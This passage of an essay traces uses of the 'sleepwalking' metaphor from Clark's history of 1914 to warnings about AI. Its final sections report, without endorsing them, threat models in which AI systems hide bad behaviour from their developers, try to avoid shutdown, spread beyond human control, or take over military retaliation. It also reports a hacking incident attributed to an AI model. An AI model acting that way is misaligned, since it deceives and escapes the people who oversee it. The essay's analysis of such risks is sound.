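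In January 2014 the magazine *Stern* published a survey on who was to blame for the war. Nineteen per cent of Germans thought that their country bore the main responsibility, 58 per cent blamed every participating nation and 9 per cent blamed only the others. Mombauer sees this as a major shift away from the consensus that followed Fischer, but that was a consensus among historians, and she cites no earlier survey of the public. Three months into the success of Clark's book, most Germans did hold the view that his critics feared he was spreading. But fewer than one German in four hundred had bought the book, and the answers may owe more to the common feeling that wars are everybody's fault.

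For a while historians who disagreed with Clark said little. In January 2014 Volker Ullrich complained in *Die Zeit* that their objections had been weak, and that Clark's critics were now being accused of taking pride in German guilt. "Fischerite" became an insult again, and a reviewer in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* called Mombauer and another author "Fischer's granddaughters", although Krzemiński had told Clark in 2013 that such bitter debates were over.

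Some of Clark's admirers drew political conclusions from his account. Münkler said that Germany could hardly pursue a responsible policy in Europe if it believed itself guilty of everything. Stephan and three historians went further in the newspaper *Die Welt*, arguing that plans for closer European union rested on the false belief that Germany had started both world wars and needed restraining. The OUPblog writer, who finds Clark persuasive, thinks that both sides overrate the matter, because Europeans who speak of Germany's burden mean Hitler and not the Kaiser. When protesters in countries hit by austerity attacked German policy, they compared it to the Third Reich. *The Centennial of the First World War* (2014), a review of the year in the journal *Osteuropa*, likewise found that political demands seldom followed from the new reading of the war.

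Wirsching (2014), in *Christopher Clark's Sleepwalkers and the Germans*, calls the German reception of Clark's book a misunderstanding. He traces it to an old feeling among Germans, revived by the eurozone crisis, that history and their neighbours treat them unjustly. He says Clark is not lenient towards the Germans and does not deny their partial responsibility. *Lunatycy czy łajdacy?* (2016), a Polish review whose title means roughly "Sleepwalkers or scoundrels?", also insists that Clark in no way absolves the Germans of responsibility.

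But Wirsching thinks Clark is partly at fault. Clark dismisses the question of blame as badly posed, but people have asked it since Germany invaded Belgium, so a historian of the war cannot set it aside. Clark also mentions the weaknesses of the German constitution and the racist ideas of the German middle class, but does not treat them as specific to Germany. Wirsching concludes that a German reader can relax, assured that something similar could have happened anywhere.

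### Anger in Serbia

Among Serbs, by contrast, Clark's account of an aggressive Serbia caused outrage, as did his comparison of the Sarajevo murders with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their national story presents Serbia as the innocent target of an imperial power, and many of them honour Princip as a hero whose shots led to the foundation of Yugoslavia. Mombauer says Clark's account made him unwelcome among Serbs who hold to this story. In 2014 the Serb-led part of Bosnia put up a statue of Princip in eastern Sarajevo, and the mayor there said Princip had not been a terrorist, though many Bosnian Muslims regard him as one.

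The title cannot explain this anger, because a Serb who took "sleepwalkers" in the everyday sense would have read it as an excuse. Serbian readers were objecting to Clark's account of events from 1903 onwards, in which the plotters in Belgrade know exactly what they want.

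## How has the image been used as a political warning, and what does it do to its hearers?

While historians argued over what Clark's title implied about 1914, politicians were already using it to talk about the present, though many were drawing on an idiom older than the book. A speaker can warn that we are "sleepwalking into" something without referring to history, but one who invokes 1914 compares the present with a particular catastrophe, and the comparison can be wrong.

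### Sleepwalkers before 2012

The Austrian writer Hermann Broch published a trilogy of novels called *The Sleepwalkers* in the early 1930s. Its main characters, a Prussian officer, a bookkeeper and a wine dealer, live between a moral order that is vanishing and another that has yet to form. The image didn't always carry a warning, since Arthur Koestler reused the title in 1959 for a history of astronomy in which men such as Kepler reach great discoveries without quite knowing how.

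The American political theorist Langdon Winner applied the image to technology. In the opening chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) he describes a "technological somnambulism", and wonders why people so willingly "sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". He attributes this partly to faith in progress and partly to the habit of dividing technology into making, which is a matter for engineers, and use, which people imagine as picking up a tool and putting it down again. On this view there is little to discuss except whether people use the tool well. He objects that a widely used device changes the life around it. A driver who passes a neighbour on foot, for example, can't easily stop and chat as two walkers would. Winner compares adopting a technology to signing a contract and learning the terms afterwards.

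Winner's sleepwalkers overlook a slow change in their own lives and, unlike Clark's, aren't watching any rivals. Winner is also describing a whole society, so it is hard to say who in particular should have been paying attention.

British officials often used the idiom in public warnings. In August 2004 Richard Thomas, the Information Commissioner, who enforced the data protection laws, told *The Times* he was anxious that Britain not sleepwalk into a surveillance society. He was worried about plans for identity cards, a population register and a database of children. In November 2006 he said that Britain was waking up to a surveillance society that already surrounded it. In September 2005, weeks after the London bombings, Trevor Phillips, the head of the Commission for Racial Equality, said that Britain was "sleepwalking our way to segregation".

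Phillips was making a factual claim about where people lived. Nissa Finney and Ludi Simpson checked it against census figures in a 2009 book whose title turns his phrase into a question, and concluded that Britain's ethnic groups were becoming more mixed. The idiom makes such claims harder to correct, because a speaker can treat anyone who doubts the danger as still asleep.

### 1914 as a lesson for leaders

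Politicians drew warnings from 1914 long before Clark. John F. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the war's first month, before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to *Thirteen Days*, his brother Robert's memoir of the crisis, the president said he would not give anyone cause to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. Robert was a devoted brother, but his memoir is still among the best evidence that the memory of 1914 made a leader more careful.

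After 2012, the title of Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* gave politicians a single word for the same lesson. In March 2014, the month Russia annexed Crimea, the German foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, had Clark give the keynote speech at an event on 1914 and on what diplomacy can and cannot achieve. Clark explained the word again that month in an interview with Kemp and Meduna. He said the leaders of 1914 made decisions that were rational from their own point of view but had "a limited awareness of the larger consequences", and that the decisions together produced an outcome that made no sense.

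In this version of the image, the leaders fail to see how their decisions will combine, whereas on the last page of Clark's book they fail to imagine the horror of the war. This version is easier to turn into advice, and Clark did so. He recommended a "rhetoric of restraint" over Crimea and open channels to Moscow. He also wanted governments to have ways of reducing tension ready, because those of 1914 had prepared for the worst and so helped to bring it about.

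President Emmanuel Macron used the image more loosely when he told the European Parliament in April 2018 that he did not want to belong to a generation of sleepwalkers that had forgotten its own past. He was speaking about nationalism and divisions within the European Union, where no country was about to mobilise for war. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in 2022 that the world was sleepwalking to climate catastrophe. In February 2023, evidently aware that the word can sound like an excuse, he told the General Assembly he feared the world was not sleepwalking into a wider war but going into one with its eyes wide open.

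### Scholz and the Kaiser

The comparison mattered most politically in Germany after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That April the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, told a private government meeting, "I am not Kaiser Wilhelm", and later repeated it to journalists. Jeremy Cliffe, writing in the New Statesman (2022), took him to mean that he would not let Germany slide into a major European war. Lloyd George had described 1914 as a slide into war, and Clark had called that description nonsense.

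Cliffe found that German commentators were drawing three lessons from the First World War. The first was the danger of stumbling into a wider conflict, which they applied to arms deliveries under headlines such as "The New Sleepwalkers". Christoph Schwennicke wrote in the weekly *Der Freitag* that sending heavy weapons to Kyiv could become the Sarajevo of a third world war. The second was the danger of a long war of attrition that neither side could win. The third was the danger of a humiliating peace like Germany's in 1919, which they believed had led to the next war. The columnist Andreas Kluth thinks the memory of that peace explains Macron's concern that a settlement might "humiliate" Vladimir Putin.

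Cliffe suggests that many Germans preferred the comparison with 1914 to one with the 1930s because they treat the Nazi period as an evil outside ordinary history, and so hesitate to draw practical lessons from it. The 1914 comparison was less persuasive to younger Germans, many Greens and Cliffe, who thought Scholz was more likely to be remembered as a new Neville Chamberlain.

### Clark's objection

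In DW's *From WWI to Russia's war* (May 2022), Clark rejected the comparison between 1914 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He said Putin had been planning a war all along, whereas "in 1914 there is no single actor who just decides to invade another territory," and each power entered for its own reasons. He considered the invasion of Ukraine simpler because Russia was isolated and Putin had made the decision himself. Martin Schulze Wessel, a German historian of Eastern Europe whom Kluth cites, draws the same contrast and thinks 1939, when one man launched an unprovoked attack, is a better comparison.

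This objection relies on Clark's own account of 1914. Austria-Hungary's ministers had set out to provoke a war with Serbia, so a historian who puts most of the blame on Vienna and Berlin could find the invasion of Ukraine more like 1914 than Clark does. Edward Lucas has a similar difficulty in a column for CEPA, an American research institute. He complains that the sleepwalker thesis is too lenient towards Prussian militarism, but then dismisses its relevance to Ukraine, arguing that nobody wanted war in 1914 and Putin clearly does.

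The Norwegian historian Arne Westad disagrees with Clark about whether the comparison is useful. At an event reported by the Harvard Kennedy School, he said that the confrontation over Ukraine was less like the Cold War than like the tense world of several competing powers before 1914. He was comparing the international situation, so he could be right even if the invasion itself was nothing like the July Crisis.

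Clark also told DW that the Russian build-up had at first reminded him of 1914. He had imagined that Putin might send 200,000 men to the border, extract concessions and bring them home again. Many people who had not studied the July Crisis also thought Putin was bluffing, so the comparison may not have caused Clark's mistake, but it didn't help him avoid it.

### Did the book help Germany to misread Russia?

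In his essay "Wie die Würfel fallen" ("How the Dice Fall"; *Lettre International*, September 2023), Hans Gutbrod, a German policy scholar who teaches in Tbilisi, argues that *The Sleepwalkers* helped shape how German policymakers thought about managing a resurgent Russia, and so may have contributed to their missing signs that the Kremlin meant to expand in Ukraine. The journalist Nick Cohen goes further and accuses the German political class of using the book to justify appeasing Putin.

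Some of the evidence fits Gutbrod's account. Steinmeier chose Clark as his speaker just as Germany had to decide how to respond over Crimea. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, was a great admirer of the book, according to Lucas's CEPA column. Clark's own advice in 2014 also leaned the way Gutbrod describes. He told Kemp and Meduna that Putin represented "a country on the defensive" with few options, and that escalation on the scale of 1914 was highly improbable when only one leader was prepared to escalate.

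The main difficulty is that the policy is much older than the book. *Dead or dormant?* (Klinke, 2025) traces it to the *Ostpolitik* (eastern policy) of the 1970s, when West Germany's Social Democrats tried to normalise relations with the Soviet bloc through closer economic ties with Moscow. According to DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, Merkel's energy and economic policy largely continued that of her predecessor Gerhard Schröder, who left office seven years before Clark published. *How Germany misread Russia for three decades* (Asschenfeldt, 2026) reviews two histories of the subject, including one on Schröder's network and Germany's path into dependence. Trade, party tradition and personal connections explain much of the policy without Clark's influence.

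German conduct after 2014 doesn't settle the matter either. *Zeitenwende*, by the think tank LibMod, describes Merkel as one of the driving forces behind Western sanctions on Russia that year, which Gutbrod's claim would not lead us to expect of an admirer of the book. But she left the idea of partnership with Russia untouched, and Germany became more dependent on Russian energy. Steinmeier made "interweaving" the two countries the central project of his foreign policy. He could have found a warning against relying on such ties in Clark, who told Kemp and Meduna that many bankers and industrialists before 1914 had thought economic ties made a great war impossible, and that it happened anyway.

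Gutbrod is most persuasive about expectations. Someone who has learned from 1914 to fear that a crisis will run out of control may watch for accidents and overreactions and fail to consider that the other side wants a war. Clark misread the Russian build-up in roughly that way. It is plausible that the book misled German ministers in the same way, but that is not evidence that it did. Nobody has produced a memorandum or minutes in which a minister uses *The Sleepwalkers* to justify a decision about Russia, so the case that it influenced policy before 2022 is weak. The case is stronger for the arguments over weapons in 2022, because the chancellor himself used the comparison, though he may have chosen it to defend a caution he already felt.

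### Experiments on metaphor

No published experiment appears to have tested how "sleepwalking" affects people who hear it. The closest research is on other metaphors, especially a 2011 study of metaphors for crime by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, published in *PLoS ONE*.

Participants read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Participants then said what the city should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, more prisons) and social reform (better schools, a stronger economy). In the first experiment, with 485 people, about three quarters of the beast group proposed enforcement, against 56 per cent of the virus group. When the researchers asked what had influenced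 them, most participants pointed to the crime figures, and only about 3 per cent mentioned the metaphor.

Two of the later experiments in the series found no effect. In one, participants only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In the other, the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows it. If they are right, Clark's title should affect readers more than his explanation of it, which comes on the last page.

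Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four experiments with the Addison report, adding a version without a metaphor and asking some participants for their views both before and after reading. They found no difference between beast and virus. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with two new experiments. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, so the old way of sorting the answers no longer worked. With updated categories, they again found an effect. Their explanation is reasonable, but an effect that depends on how researchers sort the answers is probably small.

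Warnings about climate change are a closer parallel to the sleepwalking metaphor. In 2017 Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Thibodeau reported that Americans who read about a "war" against climate change saw the problem as more urgent than those who read about a "race" against it, and were more willing to change their own behaviour.

Our guess from these studies is that talk of sleepwalking may lead hearers to favour publicity and debate, since the remedy for sleepwalking is to wake up, whereas people who hear that their leaders are gambling may want somebody to stop them. Hearers may also blame sleepwalking leaders less, as the critics of Clark's title fear. Researchers could easily test both guesses by describing the same crisis as sleepwalking, as gambling and in literal terms, then asking readers who is at fault and what should happen next. Even a clear result would be about members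 of the public reading a paragraph, not a chancellor with advisers and intelligence reports.

### Analogies in decisions for war

Research on historical analogy bears more directly on such decisions. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave political science students at Stanford an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. He varied details that had no bearing on the answer. In one version refugees fled in boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. In another they fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than those whose version recalled Vietnam. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of how much the crisis resembled each war.

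In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied Lyndon Johnson's decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops. Khong argues that an analogy does six jobs for a policymaker. They are listed below, with the answers people tended to draw from comparisons with 1914 and with the 1930s over Ukraine.

| Khong's six jobs | Ukraine as 1914 | Ukraine as the 1930s |
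|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A regional war that could draw in the great powers | Conquest by one ruler |
| Assess the stakes | A third world war | The security of his next targets |
| Suggest what to do | Restraint, and talks | Weapons for Ukraine, and firmness |
| Predict the chance of success | Poor, because neither side can win outright | Good, if others resist early |
| Judge right and wrong | Several governments share the fault | The aggressor is at fault |
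| Warn of dangers | Heavy weapons may widen the war | Concessions invite another attack |

Khong argues that analogies shaped the Johnson administration's choices in Vietnam, while sceptics say that leaders decide first and pick an analogy afterwards to sell the decision. He points out that Johnson's advisers relied on analogies in secret papers as well as in speeches, and argues that the analogy with the Korean War explains which option they chose. Korea had taught them that the United States could stop a communist invasion, but also that China would enter the war if American forces pushed too far. So they bombed gradually and rejected heavier attacks, a choice that the need to persuade the public wouldn't explain. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam was not South Korea and that the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he did not persuade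 his colleagues.

Kathryn Stoner, a political scientist quoted by Stanford University on using history to think about Ukraine, warns that policymakers may misunderstand a past case or apply it where it doesn't fit. She adds that most have no time to become experts. The officials Khong studied made both mistakes, though many had lived through the Korean War. He could show this because he had their classified memoranda and could interview those still alive. Historians will need similar records from Berlin to learn whether Scholz's comparison with the Kaiser influenced his decisions or only how he explained them.

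## What do AI commentators mean by "sleepwalking into" catastrophe?

The warning that we are sleepwalking into an AI catastrophe doesn't specify who "we" are or what the catastrophe is, so its meaning varies. "We" may be the public, governments, AI developers or everyone. The catastrophe may be a loss of control over AI systems, a war brought on by a race to build them, a gradual handover of human decisions to AI, or harms such as mass surveillance and lost jobs. The remedies differ too, since voters who haven't noticed a danger need information, while ministers who might blunder into a war need diplomats.

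### Who is asleep?

In late July 2026 a newsletter writer, gcoleman86, used the metaphor in *AI- The New Species We’re Creating* to describe the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. For "the billions of us not in the room", the race "looks much more like a sleepwalk". In this account, the public is sleepwalking into a loss of control to "a new dominant species", while the companies are pursuing superintelligence deliberately and say so openly.

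The writer gives several reasons why people have not woken up. Companies sell the technology as a friendly assistant. New models arrive every few months and people get used to each one, so there has been no equivalent of Hiroshima. Executives in Silicon Valley and Hangzhou each say they can't slow down because of the other country. gcoleman86 wants humanity to "join together" and wonders why everyone isn't already in the street. The writer mentions neither 1914 nor Clark.

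Clark's sleepwalkers were the ministers, generals and ambassadors who made the decisions. gcoleman86 uses the word for everyone except the decision-makers, which is closer to Langdon Winner's complaint about societies that adopt technologies without thinking. The executives who keep invoking a foreign rival are more like Clark's statesmen, who watched each other constantly.

Evidence from the United States counts against the idea that the public is asleep. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) for Stanford's Hoover Institution, cites a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76 per cent favoured regulating it. It also reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025. Ferguson finds it striking that Americans are reacting against AI before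 they have really felt its effects, and says that this may be paranoia or prescience. Still, people can object to a data centre because of their electricity bills without having heard of superintelligence, so gcoleman86 may be right that few of them know what the developers are aiming for.

gcoleman86 also gets a detail wrong that bears on the argument. The newsletter reports that an OpenAI system had breached another AI company and that "separately" Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had detected an intrusion by what it suspected was an AI agent. These were apparently the same event, the attack by an OpenAI model that CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* describes. An attack that reaches the national news also weakens the claim that the public has had nothing to wake it.

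In a December 2022 essay for *The Spectator*, Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, argued for a negotiated peace in Ukraine. He wrote that Europe's leaders had "sleepwalked" into the First World War, crediting the word to Clark, and that none of them would have gone in had they foreseen the world of 1918. Later in the essay he discussed weapons that choose their own targets and asked how leaders could stay in control once computers were prescribing strategy, but he did not say that anyone was sleepwalking into an AI catastrophe. Clark's best-known essays and interviews, such as his interview with Kemp and Meduna, do not extend the idea to AI either.

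### Stumbling, panicking and gambling

Other critics of the AI race use images of people who can see at least part of what they are doing. The closest to sleepwalking is stumbling, which appears in the title of a 2023 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe". *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI disaster comes gradually, cites the essay. In Karnofsky's story, developers notice early signs of bad behaviour in their AI systems and correct the cases they catch. The systems then look safe, partly because training has favoured bad behaviour that nobody detects. The developers are paying attention but misjudge the danger, which would make them negligent if they ought to have known better.

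Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, has used different images for governments and companies. At a London conference in September 2023, he said officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Fortune, 2023), which suggests people who are awake and alarmed but have no plan. He blamed the technology industry for having hampered regulation for so long. By February 2026 he was comparing company executives to people playing Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

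Russian roulette is reckless because the player knows there is a bullet in the cylinder. But he risks only his own life, while Russell was warning about human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, made the charge more precisely when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece from the same month, attacks the American government for refusing to restrain the companies and demands that it stop the development of superintelligence at once. The writer accuses President Trump of recklessness in the title, but also says that Trump "has not even begun to understand the global risks". If that is true, he is negligent rather than reckless, because a reckless person has noticed the risk. Talk of sleepwalking can also blur the distinction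 between ignoring a risk and failing to notice it.

### What lies ahead?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects all four kinds of disaster in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Aguirre uses neither the word "sleepwalking" nor the example of 1914, so his chapter is a good test of which dangers the metaphor would suit.

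The metaphor best fits the gradual handing over of decisions to AI. Aguirre thinks people will delegate more and more to AI "not because those participants want to, but because they cannot afford not to". Students already use it because other students do, and companies adopt it because their competitors have. Later, chief executives and military commanders will face rivals and enemies whose AI helps them decide faster and better. The AI's advice will be good so often that the person in charge will eventually just click "yes, go ahead". Aguirre predicts that one day we will find "we are not really in charge of much of anything anymore".

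In this account, each person knows what he is handing over and why, but nobody has decided how much to hand over in total. This is close to what Clark told Kemp and Meduna about 1914. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, fears something similar. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

Aguirre's path to war is more deliberate. He thinks a race to AGI can end in four ways:

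1. The competitors agree to stop, or somebody forces them to.
2. One of them gets there first and prevents the others from catching up.
3. They destroy one another's ability to continue.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

A government that sees a rival close to building AGI has a motive to attack whether or not the rival can control the AGI, because one it controls threatens all its adversaries and one it can't control threatens everybody. Aguirre expects sabotage of training runs or attacks on chip factories, which could escalate into a catastrophic war. These governments would be awake, and would act from fear of what a rival will soon be able to do, as Moltke did when he called for a preventive war.

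Aguirre concludes that nobody should build AGI. He thinks the race can end only if the competitors understand that it is a suicide race, which none of them can win. In his view, the superpowers reached such an understanding late in the Cold War, when they learned that a nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who met no retaliation. People who talk of sleepwalking also call for waking up, but in Aguirre's account it is the leaders who must wake up.

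Aguirre believes that developers have no reliable way to make an AI system care about what people want, and that a capable system with almost any goal will try to gain resources and avoid being shut down. A developer who doesn't know this could sleepwalk into losing control of an AI system. The metaphor doesn't fit a developer who knows it and continues, because that developer is taking a deliberate risk.

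The idiom has been applied longest to surveillance and unemployment. Richard Thomas used it in 2004 to warn Britain about surveillance. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a system, faster and cleverer than any person, watching each individual. Ferguson is undecided about unemployment. He writes that the consequences people fear "have yet to materialize and may not", but he finds it "quite plausible" that AI will make him as redundant as tractors and cars made the horse.

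| Who | Image | Whose conduct, and their state of mind | What lies ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| gcoleman86 | Sleepwalking | The public, which hasn't noticed | Loss of control |
| Kissinger, 2022 | Sleepwalking, credited to Clark | The leaders of 1914, who failed to foresee the result | War between great powers |
| Karnofsky | Stumbling | AI developers, who misread the warning signs | Loss of control |
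| Russell, 2023 | Headless chickens | Officials, who are alarmed and unprepared | Powerful AI without working rules |
| Russell, 2026 | Russian roulette | Company executives, who know the risk | Human extinction |
| Coxon | Gambling | Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the risk | Superintelligence that could kill people |
| Keep The Future Human | No single image | Everyone in a competition, who know but feel forced | All four dangers |

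The only warning in the table that refers to 1914 is Kissinger's.

*We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, a column in ITWeb, objects to this style of warning. The columnist doubts claims about superintelligence and thinks that "dramatic AI safety narratives can obscure human agency", because people who talk about machines deciding our future stop asking who approved a system, who checks its output and who answers for its failures. The columnist's example is the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored years as two digits. Predictions of an apocalypse made the problem seem beyond human control, although its causes were known and engineers could fix it.

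"We are sleepwalking" is open to this objection because it doesn't specify who "we" are. Aguirre's warnings are less open to it, since he says who would delegate what, and to whom. The exaggerated predictions about Y2K may also have been useful by helping to get the repairs done.

### Comparisons with 1914 that leave out sleep

In spring 2023 Kissinger again compared the rivalry between the United States and China with the years before 1914, this time without using Clark's word. According to the Morning Star, he told *The Economist* that the two countries were "in the classic pre-world war one situation". He said neither side had much room to make concessions, and any disturbance of the balance could lead to catastrophe. Because AI was advancing so fast, he thought they had five to ten years to come to terms. Fortune (2023) quotes his fear, from the same interview, that "machines could impose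 global pestilence".

Five months earlier, he had written in *The Spectator* that the leaders of 1914 failed to foresee the result of their actions, which suggests that better foresight would have helped them. In the interview, he instead said the problem was that neither side could back down, which foresight alone doesn't solve. Clark's account also gives some reason to doubt that any disturbance would be enough to start a general war, since several earlier crises had passed without one.

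In a CBS interview that month, summarised by Bove (2023) in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, Kissinger described the new element. He said that people in earlier arms races could form plausible theories of how they might win, but that AI was a "totally new problem". He also expected its speed to be "problematical in crisis situations". A leader might see the danger but not have time to act.

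Other writers compare AI with the railway timetables of 1914. The historian A. J. P. Taylor made these famous in *War by Timetable* (1969), which argued that plans for moving armies by rail had pushed Europe into a war that nobody had intended. The newsletter writer robertsdavidn, who is trying to understand "why AI could be our doom", retells the story. During the long peace after 1871, planners in the four big continental powers concluded that whoever gathered a vast army fastest would win the next war. Only railways could move so many men and horses, so the planners fixed what would go where, hour by hour. They couldn't rehearse, because a full trial would have been enormous and would have alarmed neighbouring countries. AI developers face a similar problem, since nobody can fully test in advance how an AI system would behave if it had real power.

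In *War by train timetable*, which isn't about AI, the historian Paul Ham cites an estimate that France needed 10,000 trains to mobilise, and compares sending the first one to pressing the nuclear button.

In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, Gavin considers the railways of 1914 as an analogy for cyber weapons. He notes that historians have challenged the older view that the war was inadvertent and caused by strict mobilisation schedules, but he still finds the comparison revealing.

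The best evidence for the older view comes from 1 August 1914. When a message from London seemed to promise British neutrality, the Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. But the Kaiser could still order the advance into Luxembourg to halt, and he let it continue only after London cleared up the misunderstanding. Moltke could not send the army east because he had deliberately dropped the plan for an eastern deployment in 1913, which removed an option the Kaiser later wanted.

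*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains a similar fictional story, though it doesn't mention 1914. Officers begin by asking AI systems for advice on plans, and find that the systems make better decisions than people. Then a new weapon shortens the time to respond to an attack. The officers fear that they will have no chance to strike back, so they "reluctantly" give the systems more control over retaliation. Military leaders had insisted for years on keeping "a human in the loop" for major decisions, but leaders on all sides give this up step by step in the interests of national security. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the term "flash wars" for conflicts that could result from such a loss of control, corrupted data, or AI systems reacting badly to each other.

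These claims are about losing control rather than failing to notice danger. The officers in the story understand the danger and say so. They give up control because they think an enemy will otherwise have the advantage, much as Moltke reasoned in July 1914.

The timetable comparison may understate the danger of automated weapons. A timetable takes effect only when somebody orders mobilisation, and Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July before approving it again the next day. A system that retaliates by itself within seconds would leave no time for anyone to reconsider.

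Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, drew nearly the opposite lesson from 1914. At an online forum in Washington, according to Breaking Defense, he recalled infantry with bayonets and cavalry with lances attacking machine guns, because armies were using radically new technology that they didn't really understand. He fears that American officers who plan and command by traditional methods would be as helpless against an enemy using AI.

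His argument is close to Clark's point about generals who had the evidence on modern firepower and drew the wrong conclusion. But his argument supports adopting AI quickly, while the timetable comparison supports keeping decisions away from AI. Both dangers may be real, and a government can't work out from a reference to 1914 which of them to worry about more.

Ferguson wrote a well-known history of the First World War, *The Pity of War*, but he doesn't compare AI to 1914. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies and one between the United States and China. He compares the companies to 1950s Mafia families fighting over narcotics, and the two countries to the superpowers before the Cuban missile crisis. The Cold War suits his argument because it ended in arms control. He wants the companies to sign a binding agreement not to release ever more advanced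 models to the public, and the two governments to limit the spread of the most dangerous ones.

Part of Ferguson's reasoning nevertheless resembles German thinking before 1914. He suggests that Xi Jinping may conclude that the risk of an American cyberattack grows the longer China waits, and so may move early to control the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories. The Soviet Union was in a comparable position between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it did not go to war. Ferguson finds American self-restraint in those years striking and sees much less of it today.

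### Research on metaphors for AI

Scholars have studied how metaphors influence AI policy, though mostly metaphors for the technology itself, each of which captures only some aspects of AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, and described how they affect research, the political agenda and the courts. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), lawmakers who see AI as a tool think of product liability, those who see it as infrastructure think of safety rules, and those who see it as an intermediary think of online platform rules. Chinese policy has used several of these frames at once.

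"Sleepwalking" doesn't work in this way, because it describes people, not AI. It is a call for lawmakers to pay attention, but it gives them no legal category to start from. The timetable comparison is more useful to them because it suggests a rule, that a person must be able to stop the process once it has begun.

Members of the public also tend to describe AI itself when asked for a metaphor. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses more than 12,000 answers that Americans gave over a year. People compared AI to an assistant, a brain, a computer, a toddler and a wolf in sheep's clothing. The question was about AI, so the answers can't show whether people also worry about those in charge of it.

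*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that metaphors can mislead users and influence which policies people prefer. It discusses literal restatement as one remedy. For example, "The AI system knows the answer" becomes "the AI system's output contains that answer", which doesn't suggest that the machine understands anything.

The same remedy works on warnings about sleepwalking. gcoleman86's warning becomes something like "most people don't know that several companies are trying to build machines more capable than any human being", which a survey could check. A warning about the slow surrender of decisions becomes "people at many organisations each hand some decisions to AI, and nobody is responsible for keeping track of the total". This second version is duller than the metaphor, but a government could act on it by making somebody responsible for keeping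 track.

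## Does the metaphor fit the people building and governing AI?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want) at Anthropic, wrote in a public post that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the post.

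Historians have to infer what Bethmann Hollweg foresaw in 1914 from his adviser's diary, and they disagree about when the adviser wrote it. Hubinger published his estimate under his own name, while doing the job it concerns. He has noticed the danger, so he is neither ignorant nor negligent, and nobody accuses him of wanting a disaster. Of the four states of mind a person can have towards a disaster, that leaves recklessness, unless he has a good enough reason to carry on.

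### What the developers have noticed

Hubinger was supporting his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Both men said that current models could not cause extinction, and Coxon told CNN that the worst these could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. They fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. The gamble they describe is the decision to keep building towards such a system, which the companies can still reverse.

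International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reprints much of what Coxon wrote. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. That comes close to accusing OpenAI's staff of negligence and Anthropic's of recklessness.

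The evidence about OpenAI is more mixed. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned of AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Coxon only said "many", so he may still be right about the rest of the staff.

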